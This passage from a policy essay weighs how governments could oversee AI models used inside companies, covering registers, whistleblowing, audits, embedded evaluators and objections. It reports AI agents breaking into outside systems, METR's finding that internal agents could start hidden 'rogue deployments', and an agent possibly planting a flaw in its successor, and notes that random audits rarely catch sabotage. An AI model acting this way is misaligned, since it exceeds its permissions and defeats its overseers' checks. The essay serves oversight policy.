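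The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require covered developers to hand over code and weights on request, but officials would have to know whom to ask. A company could use a powerful model internally for years without taking part in the bill's programme, and officials might find out only if an employee told them or the company released the model. The EU has a milder version of this problem. Companies must give the AI Office a detailed report when they place a model on the market, but for a purely internal model the Office mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures.

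The problem is worse for models than for companies. Officials already know which few companies train the most capable AI, but before July 2026 they could hardly have named the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face. A law could address this by letting officials ask any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research which models its staff use, without first proving that the law covers any of them. The company could still dispute whether a particular model needed a full report, but officials would know the model existed.

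### Checking the answers

Registering companies, as in New York, helps officials find them but not the models their staff use. A register could also list the models, but a company could leave out any it wanted to hide.

Employees are more likely to know about such a model. SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on any investigation. But Kwon and Casper point out that before reporting, an employee has to recognise the problem, understand that it matters legally and accept the risk to their career. Even so, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs in October 2026 that they had left over safety concerns, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Their evidence was valuable, but former employees may not know what a company's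 agents are doing today.

An audit can check compliance without relying on someone to volunteer information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

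To check the sample report's figure that engineers review 30% of the agent's changes, an auditor could pick 300 changes at random and look for evidence of review. If the figure is right, about 90 should have it. If the true share is 20%, only about 60 will, and chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap. But a random sample is unlikely to catch rare sabotage. If one change in 10,000 is malicious, a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including one. The auditor also needs a complete list to sample from. Comparing the company's logs with records the company keeps for other reasons, such as computing bills, would help.

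Auditors also have to be independent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but receives free access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This is better than a fee, but a company that disliked a report could still decline the next assessment. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor and guaranteeing access.

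Voluntary access has nevertheless produced findings that companies might not have welcomed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

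A government may need more than voluntary cooperation to check compliance. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with companies' cooperation, but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release. It also doesn't guarantee that a company will act if its own safety assessment differs from the government's. The committee wants legal powers of access and controls on internal deployment.

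The most thorough check would be to station inspectors inside the company. American nuclear regulators already do this at power plants, with access to live monitoring data. *Embedded Assessments* proposes a similar arrangement for AI, giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee who does the same kind of work. They could test the company's monitoring, interview staff and read agents' logs. If the company retrained its model every night, they could follow the changes without waiting for the company to decide that one was material.

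Companies have tried this on a small scale. In March 2026 one METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic. After the Hugging Face break-in, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

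Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators have a continuous presence at the company, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to the government.

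These evaluators would still need the company's permission. The paper suggests that contracts could let a company withdraw before the findings appear. A company could not dismiss an inspector who had a legal right to be there. Inspectors who spend years in one company may become too friendly with it. American banking law partly addresses this problem by barring certain senior examiners from taking paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it.

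### Objections and replies

Companies worry that oversight will expose their secrets, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence showed. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, identifies seven security risks from outside testers, including model theft, accidental exposure and access that continues after the work ends. It recommends precautions such as giving testers only the access they need, for a limited time. The paper doesn't cover access by regulators, so governments would still have to show that they can protect the information they receive.

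European Central Bank inspectors already work in lockable offices at the banks they examine, with read-only access to the relevant systems. A similar arrangement would let AI inspectors see a great deal without taking copies. Oversight could also make companies' secrets safer. Acharya and Delaney argue in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that internal models are already prime targets for theft and that companies' security is probably not enough to stop the most sophisticated attackers.

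Another worry is that oversight will delay safety research. This is a serious objection to a compulsory wait, because researchers often need the newest model to find out how it fails. A law could instead let them start immediately in a contained environment and require the company to report any escape. Accidents also cause delays, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

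Governments may also lack people who can judge what companies send them. Few organisations can do embedded assessments, and those that do them may have to take staff away from other safety research. Even skilled public testers have accidents. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the UK's AI minister, includes the AI Security Institute among the organisations that reported incidents over the summer. Outside testers should therefore have to meet the same containment rules as companies. The shortage of experts is also a good reason to closely examine only a few high-risk uses, because officials could not review every experiment.

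Kwon and Casper accept that badly drawn rules could discourage ordinary experiments. A researcher who isn't sure whether a small change requires a report may decide not to make it. The IAPS proposal reduces this uncertainty by naming changes that don't by themselves bring a system into scope, such as adding one tool, fixing a bug or editing the agent's instructions. The quarterly report would cover many small changes that add up to a large one.

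Companies could also move the work elsewhere. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, it argued that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. A light reporting duty seems unlikely to justify moving thousands of staff, but a long wait for approval might. Kwon and Casper suggest that a government could stop a company from releasing models until it complies with its rules on internal use. A company that moved abroad would then have a reason to comply if it still wanted to sell in that country, but the ban wouldn't influence one that sold nothing there. Stix and colleagues suggest offering companies energy and help with security in exchange for transparency, which would give them a reason to stay.

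The last objection is that existing law is enough. It has some force in the EU, where Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house. Liability can also encourage companies to prevent accidents they would have to pay for. But even Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who advocates using liability to control AI risk, argued in 2024 that courts would have to change how they apply it. A catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay, so he proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

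Liability also depends on victims knowing who harmed them, and two of the organisations that Claude attacked had noticed nothing. If an agent hid a flaw in the next model, the people harmed might never trace the harm back to it. Liability is worth having, but officials can't use it to learn what is happening inside a company before an accident.

### How much evidence each duty needs

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench bad rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Light duties ease this dilemma because they produce evidence without stopping much work. It is therefore reasonable to require records and notices from every company at the frontier, even if nobody yet knows which of their models are dangerous.

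A plausible route to harm should be enough to require a risk report and outside testing, even without proof that harm is likely. A model with permission to change production code or start training runs should meet that standard. Waiting for an accident before requiring the report would defeat its purpose.

Making a company stop work requires better evidence. A fixed waiting period makes sense when tests have found a dangerous ability and the company has not yet shown that its safeguards work. Requiring approval is best kept for when officials have good evidence of severe danger, such as a model that has repeatedly attacked real systems for reasons its developer can't explain. If officials required approval for every new model today, they would have no agreed test for deciding which ones should pass.

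It also matters whether anyone could undo the harm. An engineer can often reverse a bad code change, but a flaw that an agent puts into its successor may stay hidden and spread to later models. That could justify a short wait before agents help with a major training run, even on weaker evidence of danger. The wait need not delay a company that plans ahead. If the company in the timeline filed its report on day 40, a 30-day wait would end on day 70, when it had planned to start training the successor.
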